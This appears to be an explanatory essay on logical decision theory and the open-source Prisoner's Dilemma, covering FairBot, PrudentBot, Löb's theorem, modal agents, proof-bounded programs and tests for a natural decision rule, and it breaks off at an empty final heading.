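# Building a logical decision theory that does not refer to opponents' actions

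## What is a logical decision theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome depends partly on things outside its control. Nearly everyone in the field agrees that the agent should work out the payoff to expect if it takes each available action, then take the action with the highest expected payoff. They disagree about what it means to suppose that the agent takes an action. In a logical decision theory (LDT), the agent asks what would follow if its own decision algorithm had a given output, whereas in older theories it asks what would follow from a single physical act.

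The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference. Two players each choose once, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays one point more. Yet two defectors get 1 each, and two cooperators would have got 2 each.

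Now suppose the players are two copies of one deterministic program, running in separate rooms on the same input. Under causal decision theory, the standard view in academic philosophy, an agent judges an act by what it physically causes. Neither room affects the other, so a program that follows this theory treats its copy's move as fixed but unknown. If it assigns probability q to the copy cooperating, defecting is worth 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q and cooperating is worth 2q. Defecting is worth one point more whatever q is, so both copies defect and each gets 1.

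An LDT program takes into account that the same program on the same input must return the same move, so two of the four cells in the table cannot occur. It gets 2 if its output is "cooperate" and 1 if its output is "defect", so it cooperates. This argument is older than LDT. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a version from J. V. Howard, who compared the players to two good students doing the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter called this style of reasoning "superrationality" and applied it to people who merely think alike, which is much more controversial than applying it to exact copies.

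### The principle and its variants

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft from an online encyclopedia, states the principle: "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." That output may matter even where the algorithm itself is not running. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced one branch of logical decision theory, considers a subroutine S and another subroutine S′ that shares no code with S but always returns the same answer. Settling the output of S therefore also settles the output of S′.

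The principle does not favour cooperation as such. An LDT agent cooperates only when the other player's move depends logically on its own. It defects against a program that always defects, because defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0, and it also defects against a program that always cooperates, because defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2.

LDT also differs from evidential decision theory, which treats one's own action as evidence about the world. Both theories recommend cooperating with a copy of oneself, the evidential theory because one's own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate. They disagree in an example from Arbital, in which a truthful and accurate predictor writes to the owner of an apartment building. The predictor asks for $1,000 and guarantees that exactly one of two things is true: the building has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to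 deal with, or the predictor foresaw that the owner would pay. An evidential agent pays because paying would be evidence that the building has no termites, but an LDT agent keeps the money because the output of its algorithm doesn't affect whether the termites are there.

A causal decision theorist can object that LDT has the agent pretend to control things it does not control. The usual reply is that the causal calculation is itself strange, because considering "I defect and my copy cooperates" means supposing that one algorithm gives two different answers to the same question. Arbital compares this to supposing that 91 is prime on some occasions and composite on others, and argues that anyone who must suppose something false about 91 should at least suppose it everywhere. The causal theorist may answer that she was imagining a change in a physical event and was not thinking about algorithms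 at all, but by then both sides are mostly restating their starting points.

A harder problem, specific to LDT, is that nobody has a general method for evaluating logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if an algorithm had an output that it does not in fact have. If the program in fact outputs "cooperate", then "the program outputs 'defect'" is a mathematical falsehood, like 2 + 2 = 5, and it is unclear what follows from that. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises this objection against functional decision theory, a leading member of the LDT family. He also wonders why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is at worst an ordinary factual falsehood.

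The members of the LDT family differ mainly in how they handle that supposition:

- Timeless decision theory starts from a causal diagram, adds a node for the output of the algorithm, and works out what changes downstream when that node changes. Both copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma hang from one node, so both moves change together.
- Updateless decision theory has the agent choose a policy, a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation it might make.
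- Functional decision theory also chooses policies, and scores each by the payoff to expect on the supposition that the algorithm outputs it.
- Proof-based decision theory takes "my algorithm outputs this action" as a premise in a formal proof system and derives what it can about the payoff.

None of these is finished. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* says that functional decision theory leaves its key operation undefined. The timeless version has no general method for drawing its diagrams, and may not apply far beyond cases where one algorithm runs in two places. The proof-based version gives odd results in some cases, but its great advantage for studying cooperation is that researchers can write it as programs and calculate exactly how those programs interact.

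### Programs that read each other's code

The open-source Prisoner's Dilemma generalizes the case of exact copies. It is a one-shot game between programs, each of which receives the other's source code as input. Ken Binmore suggested in the 1980s that players modelled as machines might exchange their code before a game, though he still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

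Howard and R. Preston McAfee each found a program that does better than always defecting. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. A program can contain a description of its own text through quining, a standard trick in computer science. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one of them switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects because the texts no longer match, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium in which both cooperate. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered this result in 2004 and named the setting program equilibrium.

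Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical texts. It never cooperates with a defector, but it is brittle. As Arbital's *Modal combat* points out, adding a comment to one copy breaks the match, even though comments don't affect how a program behaves. If two teams implemented the same idea in different programming languages, their programs would defect against each other. Giving the program a list of approved texts widens the clique a little, but the programmer must still decide in advance which programs to trust.

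A natural repair is for the program to respond to what its opponent does and ignore how the opponent is written. The program runs its opponent's code, with itself as the opponent's opponent, and copies the resulting move. This works against simple programs. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. Against another program of its own kind, it never returns a move, because each program has to run the other before it can choose, and this repeats forever.

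One could skip the simulation and look for a pair of moves consistent with both programs' rules, an approach that Barasz and colleagues credit to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge. If each program matches the other's move, two outcomes are consistent, both cooperating and both defecting, and the rules give no reason to choose between them. If one program matches and the other does the opposite, no outcome is consistent. Both cases require some other way to resolve the circular dependence between the programs' moves.

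### Proofs in place of simulation

Instead of running its opponent, a program can look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, much as a mathematician can prove that a calculation will give an even number without carrying it out.

The usual proof system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a claim such as "this program cooperates with that one" becomes a claim of arithmetic, and PA can express facts about what PA proves. Below, □p means "p is provable in PA", → means "if … then", ↔ means "exactly when", ¬ means "not", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

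Three rules hold for provability in PA. If PA proves p, it also proves □p, since a proof is a finite object that PA can check. If PA proves that p implies q, it proves that □p implies □q. PA also proves □p → □□p, which is the first rule formalized within PA. But PA does not in general prove □p → p, which says that if p is provable, then p is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that PA proves □p → p only when it proves p.

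*Bailitis first memo* notes that four properties of the box suffice for the argument. The one not yet mentioned is that for any sentence p there is a self-referring sentence s for which PA proves s ↔ (□s → p). Now suppose that PA proves □p → p.

1. PA proves s → (□s → p), which is half of the definition of s.
2. Putting boxes around the parts, PA proves □s → (□□s → □p).
3. PA also proves □s → □□s, so it proves □s → □p.
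4. By the supposition, □p gives p. So PA proves □s → p.
5. But □s → p is the other half of the definition of s, so PA proves s.
6. Since PA proves s, it proves □s, and by step 4 it proves p.

Löb's theorem shows that a sentence p equivalent to its own provability, p ↔ □p, is provable. The equivalence alone seems to allow p to be either true and provable or false and unprovable, but PA proves □p → p, so by Löb's theorem PA proves p. Patrick LaVictoire, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), says the theorem appears often in the institute's work because programs that reason about their own output constantly encounter this kind of circularity.

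Löb's theorem also shows why PA cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. "PA is consistent" means ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥ and be inconsistent. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom gives a stronger theory, PA+1, adding the consistency of PA+1 gives PA+2, and so on.

This limit matters for programs that act on proofs. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that PA does not prove a sentence also shows that PA is consistent. PA therefore can never prove that it lacks a proof of something. It proves that DefectBot defects, but it cannot prove "PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates", although PA+1 can. If a program defects because it searched for a proof and found none, PA cannot prove that it will defect.

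These programs are idealisations, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if there is no proof to find. A real program would check every proof up to some length and then stop. Barasz and colleagues use bounded versions of Löb's theorem to extend their results to such programs, provided the bound is large enough.

### Working out a match by levels

Writing proofs to find out who cooperates with whom is slow, but there is a mechanical method. It comes from the possible-worlds treatment of modal logic, which *Semantics for GL and other modal logics* (Boolos, 2010) traces to Saul Kripke. A sentence can be true at one world and false at another, and □p is true at a world when p is true at every world visible from it. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* explains that in the version for provability, a world need not be visible from itself. For the sentences that describe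 these matches, it is enough to arrange the worlds in a single chain of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where exactly the lower levels are visible from each level.

□p then holds at a level exactly when p holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed sentence holds there, even □⊥. Level 0 thus represents the scenario in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA is in fact consistent, but it cannot rule this scenario out. From level 1 up, □⊥ fails because ⊥ is false at level 0.

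A boxed sentence □p is true at the lowest level. If p fails at any level, □p is false at every level above it, so the value of □p changes at most once. A formula contains only finitely many boxes, so its value eventually stops changing, and this final value is its actual truth value. PA proves the sentences that hold at every level, PA+1 proves those that hold from level 1 upwards, and PA+2 proves those that hold from level 2 upwards.

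Program A cooperates exactly when PA proves that program B cooperates with it. B is an opportunist that cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that A cooperates with it. If a stands for "A cooperates", b for "B cooperates" and □ for "PA proves", then a ↔ □b and b ↔ ¬□a.

| Level | □b | a | □a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |
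| 3 | false | false | false | true |

At level 0 both boxes hold automatically, which makes a true and b false. At level 1, □b fails because b was false at level 0, while □a still holds because a was true there. At level 2, □a fails because a was false at level 1, so b becomes true. Nothing changes after that. A therefore defects and B cooperates, so the opportunist gets 0 and its opponent gets 3. Because b fails at levels 0 and 1, the weakest of these theories that proves b is PA+2. A searches only in PA, finds no proof, and defects.

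Arbital works through the same pair and finds that b is equivalent to ¬(□⊥ ∨ (□□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥)), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". This agrees with the last column. It then calls the formula false, which must be a slip, because □⊥ and □□⊥ are both false of PA, so the formula is true. Its conclusion that A defects is still correct.

The method requires every mention of a player's move to be inside a box, so that each value depends only on levels already filled in. Barasz and colleagues use standard theorems of provability logic to show that there is then always exactly one solution. According to Arbital, the calculation takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the formulas.

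Program A is known as FairBot. FairBot and a more discriminating successor, PrudentBot, both achieve cooperation through formulas about what their opponents do. PrudentBot's formula also refers to what its opponent does against a third program. The open problem is to get the same good behaviour from a general rule that mentions only the agent's own possible choices and what each is worth to the agent.

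## How do the known cooperating programs work?

Every program below takes its opponent's source code, X, as input and returns one of two moves. The two simplest programs ignore the input.

```
CooperateBot(X):
    cooperate

DefectBot(X):
    defect
```

Writing these programs as formulas makes it easier to prove things about them. Let X(Y) mean "X cooperates with Y", so ¬X(Y) means "X defects against Y". Let CB, DB, FB and PB stand for CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. PA proves CB(X) and ¬DB(X) for every X.

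### FairBot

```
FairBot(X):
    search PA for a proof that X cooperates with FairBot
    if there is one, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

As a formula, FairBot is FB(X) ↔ □X(FB). The search line mentions FairBot itself, which quining allows. The last line applies both when the opponent defects and when it cooperates but PA cannot prove it. The opportunist from the previous section is in the second case, so FairBot defects against it and gets 3.

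FairBot finds a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, because CooperateBot's code has only one possible result. Both cooperate, and each gets 2. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot therefore finds no proof of cooperation, both defect, and each gets 1.

No opponent can exploit FairBot, that is, defect while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Assuming that PA is sound, meaning that what it proves is true, X does cooperate in that case, so FairBot never gets a payoff of 0.

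### Two FairBots

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their limit on proof length is large enough. This is surprising because each searches for a proof about the result of the other's search, so it seems that neither search could get started. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, over several talks, what a FairBot with such a limit would do against another. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, roughly 95% guessed that the program would reach the limit without finding a proof and defect.

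Vladimir Slepnev first proved this for FairBots without a limit, in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof for two separately written programs, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the sentence "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂", and let B be the sentence "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁".

1. By the definitions of the two programs, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. So PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
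3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half, and PA can verify this. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Joining steps 3 and 2, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. The method of levels gives the same answer. Both boxes are automatically true at level 0, so both programs cooperate there. At every later level, both programs have cooperated at all lower levels, so both boxes are still true and both programs cooperate again.

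If the two programs were identical, A and B would be the same sentence and Löb's theorem would apply directly. The longer proof is more useful because it does not require the programs to match. It works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for FairBots that search different proof systems, provided that both systems prove everything that some common system proves, and that the common system obeys Löb's theorem and can carry out the argument above. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that searches PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which still cooperates with one that searches PA+1, although the two systems contradict each other.

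Mutual defection would also have been consistent with both programs' rules. The programs cooperate because FairBot requires a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Critch and his co-authors study a program with the opposite rule, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default. The proof is the one above, with "cooperates" replaced by "defects" throughout.

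### The cold virus

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, where an LDT agent would defect and get 3.

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to dispute the idea that FairBot is right to repay an opponent that trusts it. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends, but the virus spreads more if you go out. The virus could also mutate and make you so ill that you had to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Cold viruses are very unlikely to do this. If you treat mutating or not as the virus's choice and write down the payoffs, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, and it is playing CooperateBot. You would still have no reason to go out and infect your friends to repay it for not making you sicker.

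Almost nobody would. Barasz and colleagues suspect that people want to repay CooperateBot because they imagine it as a person. Agents in the world don't come labelled, and if we are loose enough about what might have happened, nearly anything could count as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. They allow two exceptions. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, it might make sense to negotiate with it. And if you cared about the virus's welfare roughly as much as your friends' health, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

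I think the argument succeeds if the payoffs already account for everything the player cares about, including kindness to the opponent. Someone who still feels sorry for CooperateBot is probably imagining different payoffs.

Critch and colleagues add a reason that concerns populations of programs. A program that exploits CooperateBots might wipe them out, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

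### PrudentBot

PrudentBot adds a second test to FairBot's.

```
PrudentBot(X):
    search PA for a proof that X cooperates with PrudentBot
    search PA+1 for a proof that X defects against DefectBot
    if both exist, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

The added test is meant to screen out opponents that cooperate no matter what. To write it as a formula, note that PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then" that sentence. So:

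PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

Barasz and colleagues prove four things about this program.

Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and PA is sound.

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. Its search in PA succeeds, but its search in PA+1 is for a proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, which is false, so a sound theory cannot prove it. Proving that PrudentBot defects here requires PA+2. Under the method of levels, both boxes hold at levels 0 and 1, and the box for the PA+1 search fails only from level 2 upwards.

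PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. By definition, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA also proves that DefectBot defects, so FairBot could cooperate with it only if PA were inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB). PA then also proves that this sentence is provable, and hence that FairBot passes the added test. PrudentBot's formula therefore reduces to PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB), and FairBot's own formula is FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). These have the same form as the two equivalences from the match between FairBots, so the same five steps show that both programs cooperate.

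PrudentBot cooperates with another PrudentBot. It cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, so PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬PB(DB), meaning that if PA is consistent, PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Each PrudentBot therefore passes the other's added test, and PA can prove that it does. Each then cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other cooperates, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate.

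The table gives the payoff to the program on the left in each match.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### Why the added test needs PA+1

Suppose PrudentBot ran both searches in PA. To cooperate with FairBot, it would need a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. But FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The search would fail, and the modified PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against a copy of itself, because its cooperation with DefectBot is also equivalent to □⊥.

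PrudentBot's added test can use a theory stronger than PA+1. Barasz and colleagues point out that PrudentBot would then cooperate with more opponents and be no less safe, since its safety depends only on the search in PA.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows how much the details of this test matter. He considers a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. Cooperating unconditionally some of the time prevents endless mutual simulation. This program and FairBot cooperate with each other, but PrudentBot, as written above, defects against it. The program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld fixes this by requiring a proof only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at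 least θ. PrudentBot and the program then cooperate as long as θ is at most 1 − ε. The fix is easy, but it required someone to notice the problem and choose θ.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a larger class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A program X is a modal agent if its move against every opponent Z follows a fixed formula φ:

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ))

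Here Y₁ to Yₙ are fixed modal agents that are simpler than X. Every mention of a move in φ must be inside a box, so X can respond to a move only through what is provable about it.

One agent is simpler than another if it has a lower rank. An agent whose formula mentions no third program has rank 0, and any other agent must have a higher rank than every third program it mentions. This prevents circular definitions. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot's formula mentions DefectBot, so PrudentBot has rank 1, and Barasz and colleagues prove that no agent of rank 0 can match it against both FairBot and CooperateBot.

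Barasz and colleagues show that letting φ also mention X's own move adds no new behavior, as long as the mention is inside a box. In that case, a standard theorem of provability logic supplies an equivalent formula without the mention. So a program whose code refers to its own move may behave exactly like one whose code refers only to its opponent's moves.

Modal agents respond only to how their opponents behave. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that they make the same move against it. A modal agent always makes the same move against two behaviourally equivalent programs, because its formula contains only sentences about the opponent's moves, and replacing a sentence with one that PA proves equivalent never changes the truth of a formula in provability logic. The opponent's comments, variable names and programming language therefore make no difference.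 CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a reworded copy.

The equivalence has to be provable, not just true. A program that cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent always defects, as DefectBot does, but PA cannot prove that it defects. A modal agent that cooperates when it finds a PA proof that its opponent defects would cooperate with DefectBot and defect against this program.

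### Programs with a limit on proof length

A runnable program can only search for proofs up to some length k. Barasz and colleagues say that all their theorems carry over to such programs "with the right parameters", but they do not work out the parameters.

Soundness does not depend on proof length, so a FairBot that searches only for proofs of up to k characters is still unexploitable. Cooperation is harder to establish. If k is 10, FairBot will defect even against CooperateBot, because no proof is that short. When two FairBots play each other, the ordinary version of Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of cooperation exists, but not that it fits within k characters.

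Andrew Critch proved the theorem that fills this gap in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Write □ₖp for "p has a proof of at most k characters", and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. In the form that Critch and colleagues use, the theorem supposes that the proof system can prove the following for every k above some threshold:

□p[k] → p[k], where the box allows proofs of at most f(k) characters

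The function f must be computable, increasing, and eventually greater than some fixed multiple of the logarithm of k. By the theorem, the system then proves p[k] itself for every k above another threshold.

For two FairBots with limit k, let p[k] be the statement that both cooperate, and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, both programs can find it and cooperate. The proof system can prove this conditional, so the FairBots cooperate whenever k is large enough.

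The result extends beyond copies of FairBot. Critch and colleagues say that, roughly speaking, a FairBot with a large enough limit cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. FairBot may still defect against a cooperative opponent whose code is very convoluted, because it can reach its limit before it finds a proof. The journal version of the theorem, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), presents the result as a way for unexploitable programs to do better than the classical equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

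Nobody has a useful figure for how large is large enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and adds that one condition of Critch's theorem must still be established for a specific proof system before anyone can calculate the threshold. Running time is a separate difficulty, because searching through all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem does not depend on the search order, and Critch and colleagues note that two FairBots that try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

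Results that depend on a search failing are harder to transfer to programs with limits. When FairBot plays CUPOD and neither has a limit, the method of levels shows that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues could only conjecture the same result for programs with limits. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a proof system in which the symbols for the two moves are interchangeable. Swapping the symbols throughout any proof gives another proof of the same length, and swapping them throughout FairBot's code gives CUPOD's code. So when the two programs play each other with the same limit, they must make opposite moves, and since FairBot is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues also checked this proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically.

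PrudentBot's added test has the same difficulty, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only after searching for a proof and finding none. If the search is limited to proofs of length k, it is finite, and PA can prove that it fails. But as Duclaux and colleagues point out, the proof that it fails may be longer than k. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed whether a PrudentBot with such a limit exists as an open problem.

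### Where the opponent's moves enter, and where the payoffs do not

The table lists every move by the opponent X that the four definitions mention.

| Program | Cooperates exactly when | Opponent's moves mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | none |
| DefectBot | never | none |
| FairBot | □X(FB) | X's move against FairBot |
| PrudentBot | □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)) | X's move against PrudentBot; X's move against DefectBot |

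PrudentBot's formula refers to what X would do against DefectBot. X is playing PrudentBot, so what X would do against DefectBot has no direct effect on anyone's payoff.

None of the formulas contain the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Duclaux and colleagues observe the same about the programs they study, which lets them swap the two moves freely. Suppose the payoffs were swapped in the same way, so that two defectors got 2 each, two cooperators got 1 each, and a player who cooperated against a defector got 3 while the defector got 0. Two FairBots would still cooperate and get 1 each, while two CUPODs would still defect and get 2 each.

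FairBot does well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its designer saw from the payoffs that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and made cooperation the move that requires a proof. PrudentBot's designers also saw that defecting against CooperateBot yields 3 instead of 2, and they chose DefectBot as the test for such opponents. The programs carry out these decisions but contain no rule for making them.

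## What would make a decision rule natural?

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "natural" for decision rules, but they have complained about particular programs. Those complaints can be turned into tests once it is clear what each one is about.

### What researchers have complained about

Barasz and colleagues call it inelegant to give CliqueBot a list of approved opponents, which leaves all the reasoning to the programmer. They also say it feels "a bit clunky" for the definition of their own modal agents to refer to other, simpler agents, as PrudentBot's does but FairBot's does not.

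But no agent of rank 0 can match PrudentBot against both FairBot and CooperateBot, because a rank 0 agent X decides by applying a formula φ to a single sentence, "my opponent cooperates with me".

1. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. So against CooperateBot, X does whatever φ dictates when PA proves the sentence.
2. Suppose X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so PA must prove this.
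3. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
4. So against FairBot, too, X does whatever φ dictates when PA proves the sentence. X makes the same move in both matches, which means that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

X cannot distinguish an opponent that cooperates because of a proof about X from one that would have cooperated anyway, so the clunky part is necessary among modal agents.

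A reader commenting on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* says the choice of DefectBot for PrudentBot's added test seems "a little hacked", because what matters is how the opponent would respond if PrudentBot itself defected. An opponent may respond differently to DefectBot than to a defecting PrudentBot. For example, a program could defect only when its opponent's code is exactly DefectBot's. It would pass the added test, so PrudentBot would cooperate and get 2, when it could have defected and got 3.

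In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, Scott Garrabrant criticises a different program, NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates with a probability that is higher by a small amount ε. He says it "does not look like something you could get out of a general decision theory". He also points out that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. Two NicerBots raise each other's probability of cooperating to 1 and get 2 each, but a program that cooperates with probability 1 − ε against NicerBot gets 2(1 − ε) + 3ε = 2 + ε. A rule that maximised payoffs would therefore not recommend playing NicerBot against NicerBot.

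Garrabrant offers replacements for NicerBot, but he wrote those by hand as well. His list of further work includes extending them to arbitrary games and building a decision theory to go with them.

### Three ways to depend on an opponent

These complaints involve three different ways in which an agent's choice can depend on its opponent.

If a rule refers to the opponent's move, as FairBot's does, someone must decide who or what the opponent is before applying it. This is easy in a game with two labelled players but much harder elsewhere, as the cold virus example showed. A general theory of choice should therefore avoid referring to the opponent's move.

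A rule can also refer to the opponent's move against a third program, as PrudentBot's does. It is even more important that a natural theory avoid this, since that other match does not affect the agent's payoff. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example, JustBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. JustBot plays exactly like FairBot against every modal agent, but a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code exploits JustBot.

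Finally, the agent's model of the world can contain the opponent. The rule is then just to take the action with the best payoff, and the agent uses what it knows about the opponent to work out the payoff of each action. No theory can avoid this, because an agent that knows nothing about the opponent cannot tell whether cooperating will yield 2 or 0.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a rule of this last kind. It takes a description of the environment, the agent's own code, a list of actions and a ranked list of outcomes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent is part of the environment. They explain in a footnote that they use decision theory rather than game theory because they want a procedure that finds the best action even when there is no clear line between agent and environment, such as when an agent distributes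 itself across several machines.

Modelling opponents is legitimate in ordinary game theory. In a 1987 passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore argues that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He compares a player who assumes that everyone reasons as he does to a bridge expert who usually loses, but says that he played correctly and would have won if the others had too. This is a good argument for including opponents in the world model and for defecting against CooperateBot, but it does not show that the decision rule itself must mention opponents.

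Game theory's usual rule, best response, refers to opponents' actions. It selects the move with the highest payoff given what the other players do. The rule works with any payoffs and doesn't refer to a particular program, so it is far more general than PrudentBot. But, like causal decision theory, it recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma even against an exact copy of the player.

### Five tests

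The complaints suggest the following tests for a candidate rule.

1. It mentions only the agent's own choices and what they are worth to the agent.
2. It names no particular program.
3. It works unchanged in Newcomb's problem and in games.
4. It takes any payoffs.
5. It keeps PrudentBot's four properties: it is unexploitable, cooperates with itself, cooperates with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

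Any rule that passes the first test also passes the second, but it helps to apply them separately. FairBot mentions its opponent's move, but unlike PrudentBot, it names no third program, so it is closer to a natural rule.

In Arbital's version of Newcomb's problem, an excellent predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them, and typically leaves with $1,000. An agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT) takes only the opaque box, because the output of its algorithm determines both its choice and an accurate prediction of that choice, and it leaves with $1,000,000.

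Barasz and colleagues call the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma analogous to this problem, and FairBot's rule can be translated to fit it. The predictor becomes the opponent and filling the box becomes cooperating, so the rule is "take only the opaque box if PA proves that it is full". If the predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves that the agent will take only that box, the argument that two FairBots cooperate also shows that the agent gets the million. But a person had to make this translation, and if the box were provably full whatever the agent did, the translated rule would still leave the $1,000 behind, just as FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot.

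The third test has to exclude rigged problems. Arbital describes one being who hits causal decision theorists on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they choose, and another who fills the box only for agents that pick the first option in alphabetical order. Losing to either is weak evidence about whether a rule is good. Newcomb's predictor differs because it responds only to what you choose, not how you reach that choice.

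On Arbital's account, functional decision theory counts a problem as fair if the outcome depends on the agent only through how it is disposed to behave. For programs that reason by proof, Arbital also allows the outcome to depend on what others can prove about that behaviour. This makes FairBot a fair opponent, but not CliqueBot, which responds to a program's text. A natural rule therefore need not do well against CliqueBot.

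The fourth test is needed because FairBot and PrudentBot contain no payoffs, so they make the same moves whatever the payoffs are. But requiring an ideal outcome in every game would be asking too much. Barasz and colleagues note that natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, and offer no insight into how to resolve it.

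Another reason for caution is that some games between modal agents have no strong Nash equilibrium, as *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows. In an equilibrium of this kind, such as FairBot against PrudentBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no group of players can do better by changing their programs together. A rule can therefore pass the fourth test without always reaching one.

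The first four tests concern the form of a rule, and a useless rule can have a tidy form. Arbital's example is "always choose the least option in alphabetical order". This rule is very simple, and it even selects itself over Causal Decision Theory and Logical Decision Theory, since "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes first in the alphabet. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it always picks "cooperate", which makes it CooperateBot, and the fifth test rules it out.

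### Does a payoff rule only hide the opponent?

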